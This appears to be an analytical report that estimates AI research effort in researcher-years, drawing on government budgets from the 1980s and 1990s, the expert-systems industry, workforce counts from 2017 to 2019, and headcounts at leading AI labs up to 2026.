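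In total, the programme cost almost exactly the $1 billion that DARPA had promised. Roland and Shiman obtained the official figure, $1,000,417,775.68, through a freedom of information request. It was unclear from the documents whether this money had been spent or only committed. Funds for secret projects also moved in and out of the budget, though a former DARPA manager thought about as much came in as went out.

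That total does not show a large change in what the money was for. DARPA's computing office cut its AI and robotics funding from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989. A count based on the programme's name would miss this cut, because money continued to go into the Strategic Computing account until 1993.

Federal budgets also leave out the money contractors put in themselves. DARPA awarded Lockheed $13.2 million and McDonnell Aircraft $8.8 million for the pilot's assistant, and each company covered half the cost of its work. If the awards were the government's half, the work cost $44 million in total. According to the Good Science Project, DARPA also gave Texas Instruments $6 million to build a compact computer for Lisp, the main AI programming language, on condition that the company spend $6 million on software. Counting only the federal money would miss half the effort in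 both cases, as well as any commercial work that the government did not support.

### A check against doctorates

In 1987, Strategic Computing was supporting 153 projects at 91 institutions. Dividing that year's budget of $102.3 million by 153 gives about $670,000 per project, enough for about 4.5 researcher-years at $150,000 each or 11 at $60,000. Four or five people is a plausible size for a research team, but a university grant and a contract to build a vehicle may have differed greatly in size.

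Counting doctorates provides a check that does not depend on cost. Extending the earlier estimate of US doctorates back from 1995 gives about 85 new AI doctorates in 1988 and 710 over the previous 25 years. Under the earlier assumptions about careers and students, US universities contributed about 700 researcher-years in 1988. Federal spending that year implies about 1,060 without Strategic Computing and 1,830 with it.

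The budget figures should be higher than the doctorate figure, because they cover companies as well as universities. About 60% of Strategic Computing's money went to industry, and more than 20 of its 30 main contractors for software and AI were established defence firms. University projects also employed programmers and other staff without AI doctorates. A gap of one and a half to two and a half times is therefore not surprising. The similarity between the estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the doctorate figure depends on an assumed number of degrees in 1995.

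### Japan and Europe

Japan began funding pattern recognition research in 1971, providing about ¥22 billion over ten years. Its best-known AI programme was the Fifth Generation project, which a new institute in Tokyo, ICOT, ran from April 1982 to March 1993. The project aimed to build computers that could draw logical conclusions from stored knowledge. It produced five models of such machines, one with 512 processors, and cost about ¥54 billion, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum.

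At $150,000 per researcher-year, Ishikawa's $416.54 million would have paid for about 2,800 researcher-years, but 100 engineers working for eleven years add up to only 1,100. Much of the remaining money probably went to hardware. Some may also have paid engineers at the companies that built the machines, if the figure of 100 covers only the institute.

The exchange rate adds another error. Ishikawa's figures imply ¥130 to the dollar, but a dollar was worth about ¥250 in 1982. At that rate, ¥54.15 billion would be $217 million, or about 1,400 researcher-years. Early budget announcements are also an unreliable basis for an estimate, because the government set the budget for each of the project's three stages based on the results of the previous one, as described in ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*.

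Britain and the European Community started large computing programmes soon after Japan. Britain's Alvey programme began in 1983 with about £350 million over five years, including about £150 million from industry. The first phase of the European programme, ESPRIT, began in 1984 with about 1.5 billion European currency units, half from the Community and half from the participants. Both programmes covered much more than AI. Alvey had a section for knowledge-based systems, but also paid for work on chips, software engineering and user interfaces. ESPRIT included office systems and factory automation.

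If AI's share was a fifth, as in Strategic Computing, the two programmes spent about $400 million on AI. This assumes $1.50 to the pound and one dollar to the European currency unit, both typical of the mid-1980s. At $150,000 per researcher-year, that is about 2,700 researcher-years, or 540 a year. A share of a tenth would halve the result. The estimate includes industry's contribution, so adding the participating companies' AI staff from another source would count some people twice. Researchers in Europe may have cost less than $150,000 a year, which would make the true number of researcher-years higher.

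### The 1990s

AI spending is harder to identify in American budgets after Strategic Computing. DARPA's Intelligent Systems and Software programme had roughly $60 million in 1995, but some of that paid for software tools and manufacturing automation. The agency's basic research budget for information sciences, which also covered microelectronics, fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996, a fall of about 45% after inflation.

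Together these two budgets came to about $85 million in 1995, or 400 researcher-years at that year's cost of $212,000 each. The National Research Council's figure for DARPA in 1988, $187 million, is equivalent to about 1,130 researcher-years after a smaller adjustment for inflation. On these figures, DARPA's AI effort appears to have fallen by almost two-thirds in seven years.

Much of this fall occurs because the 1988 figure includes Strategic Computing. Without that programme, DARPA spent $72 million on AI that year, or about 440 researcher-years, close to the 1995 result. DARPA also funded AI research through other programmes in 1995, including one for combining military information from different sources. The budgets are therefore weak evidence that research shrank, especially since the number of AI papers in Microsoft's database more than doubled between 1990 and 1995.

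A rough estimate is that the US government paid for 19,000 researcher-years between 1965 and 2000. This assumes that it paid for 70 in 1965 and that the number grew steadily, by about 9% a year, to 377 in 1984, the figure without Strategic Computing. The effort between those dates would then be about 3,500 researcher-years. Adding 4,100 for 1984 to 1988 and a constant 960 a year from 1989 to 2000 gives the total. Including all of Strategic Computing up to 1988 would raise it to 22,000. About 60% of the 19,000 comes from the years after 1988, for which there is no federal total, so better figures for the 1990s would improve the estimate more than any new figures for the 1960s.

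## How many people worked in the expert-systems industry of the 1980s?

Government budgets leave out most of the commercial boom of the 1980s, when companies hired people to build expert systems, maintain them, and sell the software and computers for building them. Nobody took a census of these workers, so one can only infer their number from the staff figures that survive for a few firms and from rough estimates of sales. The result depends heavily on whether entering a customer's rules into a program counts as AI research.

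### What knowledge engineers did

An expert system kept specialists' if-then rules separate from the inference engine, the program that applied them to each case. The best-known commercial example was XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to turn customers' orders for its VAX computers into complete lists of parts. This was hard because some options required others, space and power were limited, and orders had to include fillers to carry signals through unused slots. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon designed XCON, and its first release had 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it over $40 million a year, according to Haigh in Communications of the ACM.

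After interviewing experts and writing the rules, knowledge engineers ran the system on test cases and went back to the experts when it made a mistake. A reader who helped move XCON into everyday use at DEC recalled in a comment on Software Memories' *AI memories* that new rules often sent the program into an endless loop, and that finding the cause took hours. By 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems.

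### Staff and revenue at the vendors

Four start-ups led the American software business: Teknowledge, IntelliCorp, Inference and Carnegie Group. They mainly sold shells, which were expert systems without the rules, so that customers could add their own. Other start-ups built Lisp machines, computers designed to run Lisp programs quickly. The largest, Symbolics, and its closest rival, Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), both grew out of MIT's AI laboratory.

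Most of the staff figures come from Phillips (1999), *If It Works, It's Not AI*, a thesis that traced these firms through press reports and interviews. The staff figure for Symbolics comes from an insider's account, History of CG's *symbolics graphics division*, and its revenue from Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, *Symbolics, Inc*. For several other firms, the only figures are revenues that founders and early employees recalled at a 2018 meeting, recorded in Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018).

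| Firm | Staff | Revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolics | over 650 (1985) | $114 million (fiscal 1986) | History of CG; Graylin and colleagues |
| LMI | 170 (1985) | $10 million (1984) | Phillips |
| Carnegie Group | 175 (about 1992), 300 (by 1998) | over $30 million (1990s) | Phillips; Computer History Museum |
| AICorp, a maker of mainframe software | 140 (1990, with a firm it had just bought) | $4.5 million (1985) | Phillips |
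| Teknowledge | unknown | about $25 million (mid-1980s) | Computer History Museum |
| IntelliCorp | unknown | $22 million (1989) | Phillips |
| Inference | unknown | $20–30 million (at its largest) | Computer History Museum |
| Syntelligence, which sold to banks and insurers | unknown | $10–20 million (late 1980s) | Computer History Museum |
| Advanced Decision Systems, a government contractor | unknown | over $20 million (late 1980s) | Computer History Museum |

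Recollections three decades later can be very inaccurate. Mark Fox, a founder of Carnegie Group, thought the company sold for about $15 million in 1998, but Phillips cites the buyer's announced price of $35 million. Peter Friedland of IntelliCorp had brought company papers to the meeting, and his figure of about $20 million for IntelliCorp's best year is close to Phillips's.

### Inferring staff from revenue

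Dividing a firm's revenue by the revenue per employee at a similar firm gives a rough headcount. Carnegie Group had 300 people and $30 million in revenue, or $100,000 per employee, which is about $67,000 in 1986 prices. Symbolics took in about $176,000 per employee, partly because it sold expensive hardware. At a middle value of $100,000, Teknowledge would have had about 250 people in the mid-1980s, but the Symbolics ratio gives about 140 and the Carnegie Group ratio about 370.

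Sales per person depend as much on the year as on the choice of firm. LMI's 1984 sales divided by its 1985 staff come to $59,000 per person. Phillips also reports that LMI had 13% of a $200 million market for Lisp machines in 1986, which would be $26 million, or $153,000 per person with the same staff.

Losses distort the result too, because a firm losing money can employ more people than its sales would support. Teknowledge lost $10 million in 1988 on revenue of $14 million, so it spent about $24 million. At $100,000 per employee, its revenue implies a staff of 140, while its spending implies 240.

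For the Lisp-machine makers, market shares are a better guide to employment. Symbolics had 58% of the 1986 market and about 11 employees for each percentage point, while LMI had about 13 employees per point. At those ratios, Texas Instruments, Xerox and the smaller makers, which shared the remaining 29%, would have employed between 325 and 380 people on Lisp machines. Adding the 820 at Symbolics and LMI gives a total of nearly 1,200.

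### What the market surveys measured

Surveys of the whole market are more useful than adding up figures for individual firms, because the firms had their best years at different times. The most candid survey is Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), the January issue of a newsletter that Paul Harmon edited. The newsletter asked vendors for their sales and staff numbers, talked to selected customers, and then adjusted the data until they seemed more or less consistent, a method Harmon called "less than scientific". He did not believe any specific number was correct, and said that earlier figures had usually been a little high.

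By this estimate, US vendors of expert-system tools earned $80.5 million from products and $24.2 million from consulting in 1989, or about $105 million in total. The table behind that total lists $23.5 million for mid-sized tools and puts consulting at 30% of product income, but the text gives about $30 million and 35 to 40%. Using the text's figures raises the total to about $120 million. At $100,000 of revenue per employee, the vendors would have had between 1,050 and 1,200 employees.

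Ovum, a British research firm, estimated vendors' income at about twice Harmon's figures. Harmon suspected that Ovum had overlooked discounts and the cheaper licences that large customers negotiated. If Ovum was right, the vendors may have employed over 2,000 people.

An earlier Ovum report relied partly on a survey of users. *Expert systems* (Johnson, Hewett and colleagues, 1988), an extract from that report, says that Ovum found working expert systems at 19 of the 29 banks it contacted in the United States and Europe. Ovum studied 12 of these more closely, and at least seven had put their systems into operation within the previous year, which suggests that much of this work was new in 1988. Because Ovum chose banks that were ahead of the rest, the results are of little use for estimating how many ordinary companies had AI staff.

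The consultancy INPUT used an even looser method for *Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985). Its analysts reviewed published information, talked to knowledgeable people and reached their conclusions "intuitively". They found few practical applications so far and described knowledge engineering as a profession that was only just emerging. This fits Ovum's finding that most banks' systems came later.

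Forecasts from the time are much less reliable evidence than estimates of past sales. Phillips found 1986 predictions that the AI market would reach $2 billion to $12 billion in 1990, but actual sales that year were about $400 million. A staffing estimate based on those predictions would have been five to thirty times too high.

### AI groups inside large companies

Most of the workforce built expert systems for their employers' own use, and these people are the hardest to count because their companies had no sales of the systems to report. Johnson and colleagues wrote that internal programmes at electronics companies such as Siemens, Bull and Olivetti dominated the business in much of Europe. In the United States, Harmon taught hundreds of people at Texas Instruments, but many were ordinary programmers, and attending a course did not make them full-time AI staff.

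The number of expert systems in use gives a rough estimate of how many people worked on them. In January 1990, Cutter Information Corp. reported several hundred medium-sized to large systems in use and several thousand smaller ones. Assuming that 300 large systems each occupied five people and 3,000 small ones each took a quarter of one person's time, companies had about 2,250 full-time equivalents working on them. Ten people per large system would raise the total to 3,750.

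Some of these people were experts in other subjects who wrote the rules themselves. Edward Feigenbaum, a co-founder of Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, recalled at the Computer History Museum meeting that DuPont bought cheap software for personal computers and taught its chemists to be their own knowledge engineers. If 1,000 chemists each spent two weeks a year on expert systems, they would add only about 40 full-time equivalents.

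Sales of cheap software do not show how many people worked in the industry. Paperback Software had sold some 60,000 copies of its VP-Expert shell by early 1990, many of them to schools.

Published headcounts can be far too high, even for famous projects. Haigh reports that Doug Lenat got 400 researchers and more than $500 million for Cyc, an attempt to give computers everyday knowledge. The money came from MCC, a research consortium of American companies. Lenat's recollections suggest that these figures describe the whole consortium, which had 450 people and received $40 to $50 million a year from its members. Cyc received about $40 to $50 million in total over its ten years there. At $150,000 per researcher-year, this would have paid for about 300 researcher-years, far fewer than the 4,000 that 400 people would have worked in ten years.

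### How much of the work was research

Work in the industry ranged from inventing methods to selling computers. Inference developed a way for its expert-system shell to reason about several hypothetical situations at once, and Syntelligence devised a programming language that handled probabilities. Both count as research on AI methods. Making a shell run on another company's computers is tool building, and writing rules for one airline or bank is application work.

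Vendors spent much of their time on applications. Custom software brought in 90% of Carnegie Group's revenue in 1986 and still 70% in 1990, according to Phillips. Teknowledge had three units, one for products and training, one for custom applications and one for government research. Denny Brown, who worked there, told the Computer History Museum meeting that custom applications made the most money. At Inference, by contrast, software licences brought in perhaps 60% of revenue.

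Some customers also paid for work that was close to research, though they didn't call it that. Fox recalled that Carnegie Group's early clients often didn't need a finished product and wanted to find out what AI could do for them. Advanced Decision Systems worked mostly on applied research and prototypes for the US government. It reused one basic design for two or three dozen projects over 12 years, so much of this work adapted an existing method to new data.

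Research was central to Symbolics, which Graylin and colleagues compare to an academic institute where groups followed their own interests. But much of that research was on chips, operating systems and programming tools, which count only under the broad definition. Symbolics also had a factory and 35 sales offices.

The table divides the American workforce by type of work. It includes 1,100 people at tool vendors, 200 at general software houses (which Harmon thought earned over $20 million from expert systems) and 200 at contractors such as Advanced Decision Systems. No firm published such a split, so this one is an estimate that fits these accounts.

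| Group | New methods | Tools and Lisp machines | Applications | Sales, manufacturing and other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendors, consultants and contractors | 150 | 300 | 450 | 600 | 1,500 |
| Lisp-machine makers | 60 | 420 | 0 | 720 | 1,200 |
| Groups inside large companies | 110 | 110 | 2,030 | 0 | 2,250 |
| Total | 320 | 830 | 2,480 | 1,320 | 4,950 |

On these figures, 320 people, or about 6% of the workforce, did research on new methods. The middle definition includes only these people. The narrow definition gives almost the same number, because nearly all of them would have called their work AI. The broad definition adds the people who built tools and applications, for a total of 3,630, but leaves out the 1,320 in sales, manufacturing and administration.

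The total of 4,950 is probably too high for any single year, because the groups it counts were not all at their largest at once. The Lisp-machine makers were largest around 1985 and 1986, when conference attendance also peaked, but companies' own groups were still growing in 1989. The industry was tiny before 1983. If the decade amounted to four years at the level in the table, the United States had about 14,500 researcher-years under the broad definition and 1,300 under the middle one. If the share of research on new methods were twice as high, the middle figure would be 2,600.

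### The contraction after 1987

The makers of specialised hardware suffered first. Cheaper general-purpose computers had become fast enough to run the same software. LMI filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. Symbolics hired a new chief operating officer in December 1986, who cut staff and held back research spending. Symbolics' product revenue fell from $101.6 million in fiscal 1986 to $55.6 million in fiscal 1988, although its service revenue doubled to $25.5 million. If staff numbers fell in proportion to total revenue, the company lost about 190 of its 650 people.

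All four leading software start-ups also made losses and cut staff in 1987 and 1988, according to Johnson and colleagues. Teknowledge merged with American Cimflex, a maker of manufacturing systems. Yet Johnson and colleagues expected the expert-systems business to grow by over 30% a year well into the 1990s. Sales kept rising for a time. Cutter Information Corp. put vendors' income at $88 million in 1988 and $105 million in 1989, and Harmon declared the AI winter over.

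That was too optimistic for several firms. Peter Hart, a co-founder of Syntelligence, remembered that in January 1990 the company had enough cash to last a year without a sale, and that it made no sales that year. Hart closed it in early 1991 and blamed the recession in banking and insurance, not disappointment with AI. IntelliCorp made its last profit in 1989.

Many people changed employers but did much the same work. Part of LMI's software team left in 1986 to found Gensym, which sold expert systems for controlling industrial processes. By 1999 Gensym had over 250 employees, more than LMI had ever reported. Syntelligence's largest customer, a British insurer, bought its assets and hired many of its technical staff. The consulting firm Booz Allen and Hamilton bought Advanced Decision Systems in 1991.

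Other firms kept their staff but changed what they called their products. By 1988 Lucid, which sold versions of Lisp, was avoiding the AI and expert-systems labels. Inference moved into customer-support software that found answers by comparing a new problem with past cases, and Brad Allen recalled that this business brought in $20 to $30 million a year (Computer History Museum).

Carnegie Group and Gensym alone had about 550 employees in the late 1990s, half the 1989 estimate for all American tool vendors. Perhaps half of the vendors' jobs survived in some form, then, although Carnegie Group had by that time moved largely into customer-relations software. A search for "expert systems" or "AI" would miss many of these people and exaggerate the decline. Leaving them out would hardly affect a count of research on new methods, because most of them built applications.

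### Effect on the totals

The earlier budget calculation implies that the US government paid for about 6,300 researcher-years in the 1980s, excluding Strategic Computing. Adding the industry's 14,500 under the broad definition would more than triple that number, while adding the 1,300 under the middle definition would raise it by about a fifth. The true increase would be smaller, because federal contracts paid some of the same people.

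The effect is smaller when the comparison covers the whole world. Applying the chained growth rates for AI papers to the worked example for 2024 gives about 77,000 researcher-years for the 1980s. The American industry would add 19% to that under the broad definition and less than 2% under the middle one.

The expert-systems industry adds little to the total since 1956. Its 14,500 researcher-years equal about 0.4% of the main, publication-based estimate of 4.1 million up to 2024, and 1.6% of the lowest estimate, 0.9 million. Doubling the 14,500 to allow for Europe and Japan would still add less than 1% to the main estimate, and including the work done in 2025 and 2026 makes that share even smaller.

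## How many people have done AI research in companies since 2012?

Companies have done far more AI research since 2012 than they did in the 1980s. Around 2012, deep learning began to beat older methods at recognising images and speech, and technology companies hired many of the people who understood it. *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce* (Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold, 2019) cites a finding that the share of deep-learning papers with a company author rose from about zero in 2006 to 40% in 2014. By 2025, companies were producing almost all the models on Epoch AI's list of notable models.

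The 40% is a share of papers, and companies may have employed a different share of the researchers. If every paper had four authors, and each paper in that 40% had only one who worked for a company, companies supplied 10% of the authors. But companies also keep some of their research secret. Finding out how many people they employed requires counting staff, and estimates vary widely.

### The rival counts of 2017 to 2019

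Element AI, a Montreal start-up that built AI software for other companies, made most of the early counts. The Chinese internet company Tencent and Diffbot, a Californian company whose software extracts facts from web pages, made two others. The figures below come from VentureBeat (2019), Xconomy's *Diffbot’s A.I. Engine Draws Global Map of Machine Learning Expertise* and IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* (2018), a reprint of a Bloomberg article.

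| Who counted, and when | Number | Whom they counted |
|---|---|---|
| Element AI, 2017 | fewer than 10,000 | People active at academic AI conferences in the past seven years |
| Tencent, December 2017 | 200,000–300,000 | AI researchers and industry practitioners |
| Element AI, February 2018 | about 5,000 | People publishing and presenting at AI conferences |
| Element AI, February 2018 | about 22,000 | LinkedIn members with AI terms and coding skills in their profiles and a doctorate from a limited range of years |
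| Element AI, February 2018 | at most 90,000 | The same, with a doctorate from any year |
| Diffbot, 2018 | 720,325 | People with machine-learning skills |
| Element AI, April 2019 | 22,400 | Authors at 21 AI conferences in 2018 |
| Element AI, April 2019 | over 36,000 | LinkedIn members who describe themselves as AI specialists |

The highest figure is 144 times the lowest, and both appeared in 2018. Most of the gap comes from differences in who was counted. Dropping the limit on when people earned their doctorates raised the count from 22,000 to 90,000. Tencent's 300,000 is 3.3 times the 90,000 figure and includes practitioners as well as researchers. Diffbot's figure is 2.4 times Tencent's, even though it covers only machine learning, because it includes anyone with some skill in the subject. Zwetsloot and colleagues concluded that no single number is correct, since a researcher who can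 lead a laboratory and a programmer who can follow a machine-learning tutorial might both count as AI workers.

Sources also disagree about the date limit on doctorates. According to IndustryWeek, Element AI searched for people who had earned a doctorate since 2015. BetaKit's *Element AI global talent report* says the doctorate had to be earned no later than 2015, which was meant to ensure some years of work experience. That reason makes sense, but BetaKit's version fits the numbers badly. If it were right, the 68,000 people added by dropping the rule would all have finished their doctorates in little more than two years, while North American universities were producing only a few hundred AI doctorates a year. Either IndustryWeek has the rule right or Element AI relaxed other criteria too.

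Element AI's counts are no easier to compare, because three reports in a row counted researchers differently. The count of conference authors rose from 5,000 to 22,400 in a year, but Element AI (2019) covered 21 conferences and the previous report covered three. According to VentureBeat, the number of authors grew on a consistent basis by 19% in that year and by 36% in the three years from 2015. The next report used papers on arXiv instead of conferences, because limited places at conferences hid some of the field's growth (Content Engine's *Element AI Founder Releases 2020 Global AI Talent Report* (2020)). It also added estimates for engineering jobs.

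Tencent's method is harder to judge. The Verge, quoted in Slashdot's *Tencent Says There Are Only 300,000 AI Engineers Worldwide*, complained that the study gave little detail on how it reached its figures. Chen's *China’s AI dreams stymied by shortage of talent* reports that about a third of the 300,000 were at 367 universities. That is about 270 people per university, which is plausible only if Tencent included students or people who mainly used AI. Tencent thought fewer than 1,000 people in the world could steer AI research.

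Both companies had reasons to describe a shortage. Tencent wrote its report with a recruitment website and compared its figure of 300,000 with a demand for millions. Element AI sold its services to companies that might otherwise have hired their own specialists. Its chief executive, Jean-François Gagné, told Bloomberg that the aim was to persuade governments and universities to train more people. These motives don't show that the numbers are wrong. However, newspapers and recruiters widely repeated the figure of 10,000 before Element AI explained where it came from.

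The counts differ less when converted to researcher-years. If 30% of the 22,400 conference authors worked for companies and spent 60% of their time on research, they would have contributed about 4,000 researcher-years in 2018. If the 200,000 people whom Tencent placed outside universities spent 10% of their time on new methods, they would have contributed 20,000, five times as many. The percentages of people and time are guesses. The lower figure leaves out people who never published at a major conference, so the true number for the middle definition of AI research probably lies between the two.

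### What each kind of record gets wrong

LinkedIn members write their own profiles and can add "AI" to a job title without changing jobs. VentureBeat reports that the number of self-described AI specialists rose by 66% in the year to 2019. If the true number of specialists grew by 19%, as the number of conference authors did, the number of self-described specialists per actual specialist rose by about 40%. LinkedIn also has few members in China, and Element AI acknowledged that its search favoured people who described their work in English.

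Counts based on author affiliations miss company researchers who don't publish. Element AI acknowledged that its count might leave out private labs, according to TechHQ's *There’s a global AI talent shortage, and a lack of diversity*. The undercount can also grow over time. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *The U.S. AI Industry’s Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is Increasing* used data up to 2020 to compare American companies' AI publications with their advertisements for researchers who knew machine learning. Demand for researchers was rising, but the number of publications was not. If the companies filled the jobs they advertised, counting their published authors would therefore understate the growth in researchers during those years.

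Patents name inventors and their employers, but they have a similar weakness, because companies that prefer to keep a training method secret have no reason to patent it. Patent offices also usually publish applications only after 18 months, so counts for the latest years are incomplete. A company's AI patents may also rise because its lawyers have become more active, even if it is doing no more research.

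Job advertisements describe work in more detail than job titles. In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) trained a classifier to pick out advertisements for people who build AI systems. For each occupation, they multiplied the share of advertisements that were for such jobs by the number of Americans in that occupation. The share was 94% for machine-learning engineers and 52% for data scientists. The estimated total across all occupations was about 519,000 AI developers in the United States in March 2026. CSET's older method, which counted everyone in certain occupations, would have given nearly 28 million, or 54 times as many.

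The method assumes that AI developers' share of the jobs in an occupation equals their share of its job advertisements. Companies advertise more often for jobs that people leave quickly or that are growing fast. If companies advertise an AI developer's job twice as often as another data scientist's, AI developers would fill 35% of data-science jobs instead of 52%.

The classifier may also add error. In a test on 108 hand-labelled advertisements, its precision was 86% and its recall 95.6%, which would make its count about 11% too high. But AI jobs made up 42% of the test sample and only 0.3% of the 484.6 million advertisements since 2010. The test was too small to rule out the classifier wrongly accepting one in a thousand non-AI advertisements, which would account for 483,000 of the 1.6 million AI jobs it found.

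Company accounts give reliable totals, but they seldom separate researchers from other staff. Pay is also a poor guide to headcount. Anthropic's personnel expenses were $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). The company probably averaged about 3,300 staff over those months, so each cost about $1.9 million a year, much of it in shares. An estimate based on $500,000 per person a year would have put the staff at 12,600.

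### Staff at the leading labs

Published headcounts give a rough series for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's begins with 52 people in 2016, which Epoch AI took from the tax return of OpenAI's non-profit. That figure covers everyone who worked there at any time that year, so the year-end number may have been lower. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* gives headcounts for both companies in 2023.

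The later figures for OpenAI come from two reports. Palazzolo and Muppidi (2025), in *OpenAI*, put its staff at more than 3,000. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and a plan to reach about 8,000 by the end of the year. The 2024 and 2026 figures for Anthropic come from its registration filing, as reported by EconoTimes.

| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic |
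|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 52 | not yet founded |
| Early 2023 | 375 | 85 |
| Late 2023 | 770 | 300 |
| End of 2024 | – | about 940 |
| November 2025 | over 3,000 | – |
| March 2026 | about 4,500 | – |
| September 2026 | – | about 5,300 |

OpenAI grew by about 38% a year from the end of 2016 to February 2023, then by a factor of about 2.2 a year until March 2026. Anthropic grew more than threefold a year in 2023 and 2024, and by a factor of 2.7 a year after that.

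Market-research firms sell higher estimates. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, used mostly their figures and put OpenAI's staff at about 7,400, more than twice the number that Palazzolo and Muppidi gave a few months later. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, cautioned against the higher numbers. The figure of 4,500 reported in March 2026 also supports the lower estimates, because OpenAI was hiring quickly and is unlikely to have lost thousands of people after the post. The post also put Anthropic's staff at about 2,300, roughly a quarter more than it would have had at the time if it had grown steadily between the filing's two figures.

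The post estimated that Google DeepMind had about 6,700 staff in 2025 and was growing by 40% a year, but half of its data points for the company came from a single source. The staff estimate is at least consistent with Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* (2025), in which OpenAI and Anthropic had far fewer staff than Google DeepMind.

The growth rate is harder to interpret, because in 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other large AI group. Google Brain's staff were already doing AI research, so the move didn't add to the field's total. If 2,000 of the 6,700 came from Google Brain, excluding them would lower growth over the ten years only from 40% to about 35% a year. The merger would distort the growth rate much more in a series that began in 2022.

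*Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* found too few figures to estimate growth at Meta's AI division, Elon Musk's company xAI or the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its most recent estimate for each was lower than those for the other three labs.

Old figures are a problem for all of these companies. Epoch AI warns that headcounts in the press may be months out of date. At OpenAI's recent rate of growth, a three-month-old figure is about 18% too low. Imprecise dates also affect growth rates. Many estimates in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* were dated only by year, and moving them within that year could change a company's growth factor by up to 0.4.

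### How many of them do research

All these figures include people in sales, law and operations. In early March 2026, research made up 12% of the open jobs at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31% and 28% (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*). OpenAI's 21 open jobs in chip development were 3% of its total, so it was advertising about 700 jobs, about 50 of them in research.

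These shares describe the jobs a company wants to fill, and one advertisement can lead to several hires or none. They are probably lower than the share of existing staff who do research, because AI labs usually hire researchers first and add sales staff once they have a product. They also leave out engineers who design and run experiments, whom the middle definition includes.

Still, they suggest that research staff have grown much more slowly than total headcount. Suppose half of Anthropic's 940 employees at the end of 2024 were researchers, as are 12% of the 4,360 people it has added since. Anthropic would now have about 1,000 researchers, or 19% of its staff, and their number would have grown by about 50% a year while headcount grew by 170% a year. If a quarter of the new staff did research, to allow for the engineers, the number of researchers would have doubled every year.

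Google DeepMind probably has a higher share of researchers, because Google's sales staff sell its models. Epoch AI's *AI Companies* also notes that Google may not count support staff as AI employees when OpenAI would. Epoch AI tries to exclude part-time data contractors from its figures, but companies differ in what they outsource. In March 2026, xAI was advertising 27 jobs in labelling and other human data work, which the other labs either contract out or advertise less openly.

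If Google DeepMind kept growing by 40% a year and OpenAI hired as planned, the three labs had about 21,000 staff in September 2026. If half of Google DeepMind's staff and a quarter of the staff at the other two did research, the labs would contribute about 7,700 researcher-years a year. That is about 2% of the 344,000 in the publication-based example for the whole world in 2024, even though these labs train the strongest models available to the public.

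### Headcounts and computing power

Economists use company headcounts to study whether computing power can take the place of researchers. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which describes how far companies shift from staff to computing when computing becomes cheaper relative to wages. One can estimate it from

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

where K is the computing power a company uses for research, L its research staff, w their wage and r the price of computing. If σ is above 1, computing takes a growing share of the research budget as it becomes cheaper, and it can largely replace researchers. If σ is below 1, a company with more computing power and no more researchers soon gains little.

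Few companies publish L, so estimates of σ usually have to use total headcount instead. If research staff are a constant share of headcount, this changes only the constant term. But if the share fell from 60% to 20% while wages rose tenfold relative to the price of computing, the estimate of σ would be too low by ln 3 / ln 10, or about 0.48. A true value of 1.2 would then appear as 0.72, which would reverse the conclusion.

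The choice of source can matter almost as much. Using 7,400 instead of 3,000 for OpenAI's staff at the end of such a series would lower the estimate by about 0.39. With so few companies and years to study, errors this large make headcounts a weak basis for deciding whether researchers or computing power limit progress.

### Chinese companies

Zwetsloot and colleagues wrote in 2019 that nobody had produced a credible estimate of China's AI workforce. LinkedIn searches missed most of it, and Diffbot had poor coverage of the Chinese web. Data on individual Chinese companies is still incomplete. Epoch AI, for example, had too little data to include Alibaba, one of China's largest AI developers, in its database.

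A narrow definition of an AI researcher can exclude many staff at Chinese companies such as Tencent. Tencent's AI laboratory opened in April 2016 and had more than 70 researchers with doctorates and more than 300 engineers, according to *Tencent Ai Lab*, an undated author biography on the website of the bookseller Porchlight Books. A count limited to people with doctorates, like Element AI's in 2018, would leave out about four-fifths of them. Some of the engineers surely worked on applications, since the laboratory served Tencent's games and social networks, but others probably built and tested new methods.

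Foreign laboratories also make it harder to count researchers by country. Baidu, another Chinese internet company, set up research laboratories in the United States to recruit people there. Those researchers would appear in both a survey of American workers and Baidu's own headcount, so adding the two would count them twice.

China produced 29% of AI publications in 2024. If Chinese companies also employ 29% of the world's company AI researchers, a count that omits them needs to rise by roughly 40%. Their true share could be higher or lower, because China's publications come from universities as well as companies.

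### Growth before and after 2022

The series of American job advertisements is the best evidence of how fast company research grew as a whole, although it covers all employers. The leading labs are too small and unusual to show this. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita found 331,445 advertisements for AI developers in 2025 and about 1.6 million since 2010. Steady growth of about 26% a year would produce both numbers. Part of that growth reflects an increase in advertisements of all kinds, of which the database held about 41 million for 2025, compared with an average of 30 million a year.

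| Series | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Authors at AI conferences (VentureBeat) | 2015–2018 | 11% |
| US advertisements for AI developers (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita) | 2010–2025 | about 26% |
| OpenAI staff | 2016 to February 2023 | 38% |
| OpenAI staff | February 2023 to March 2026 | about 120% |
| Anthropic staff | End of 2024 to September 2026 | about 170% |

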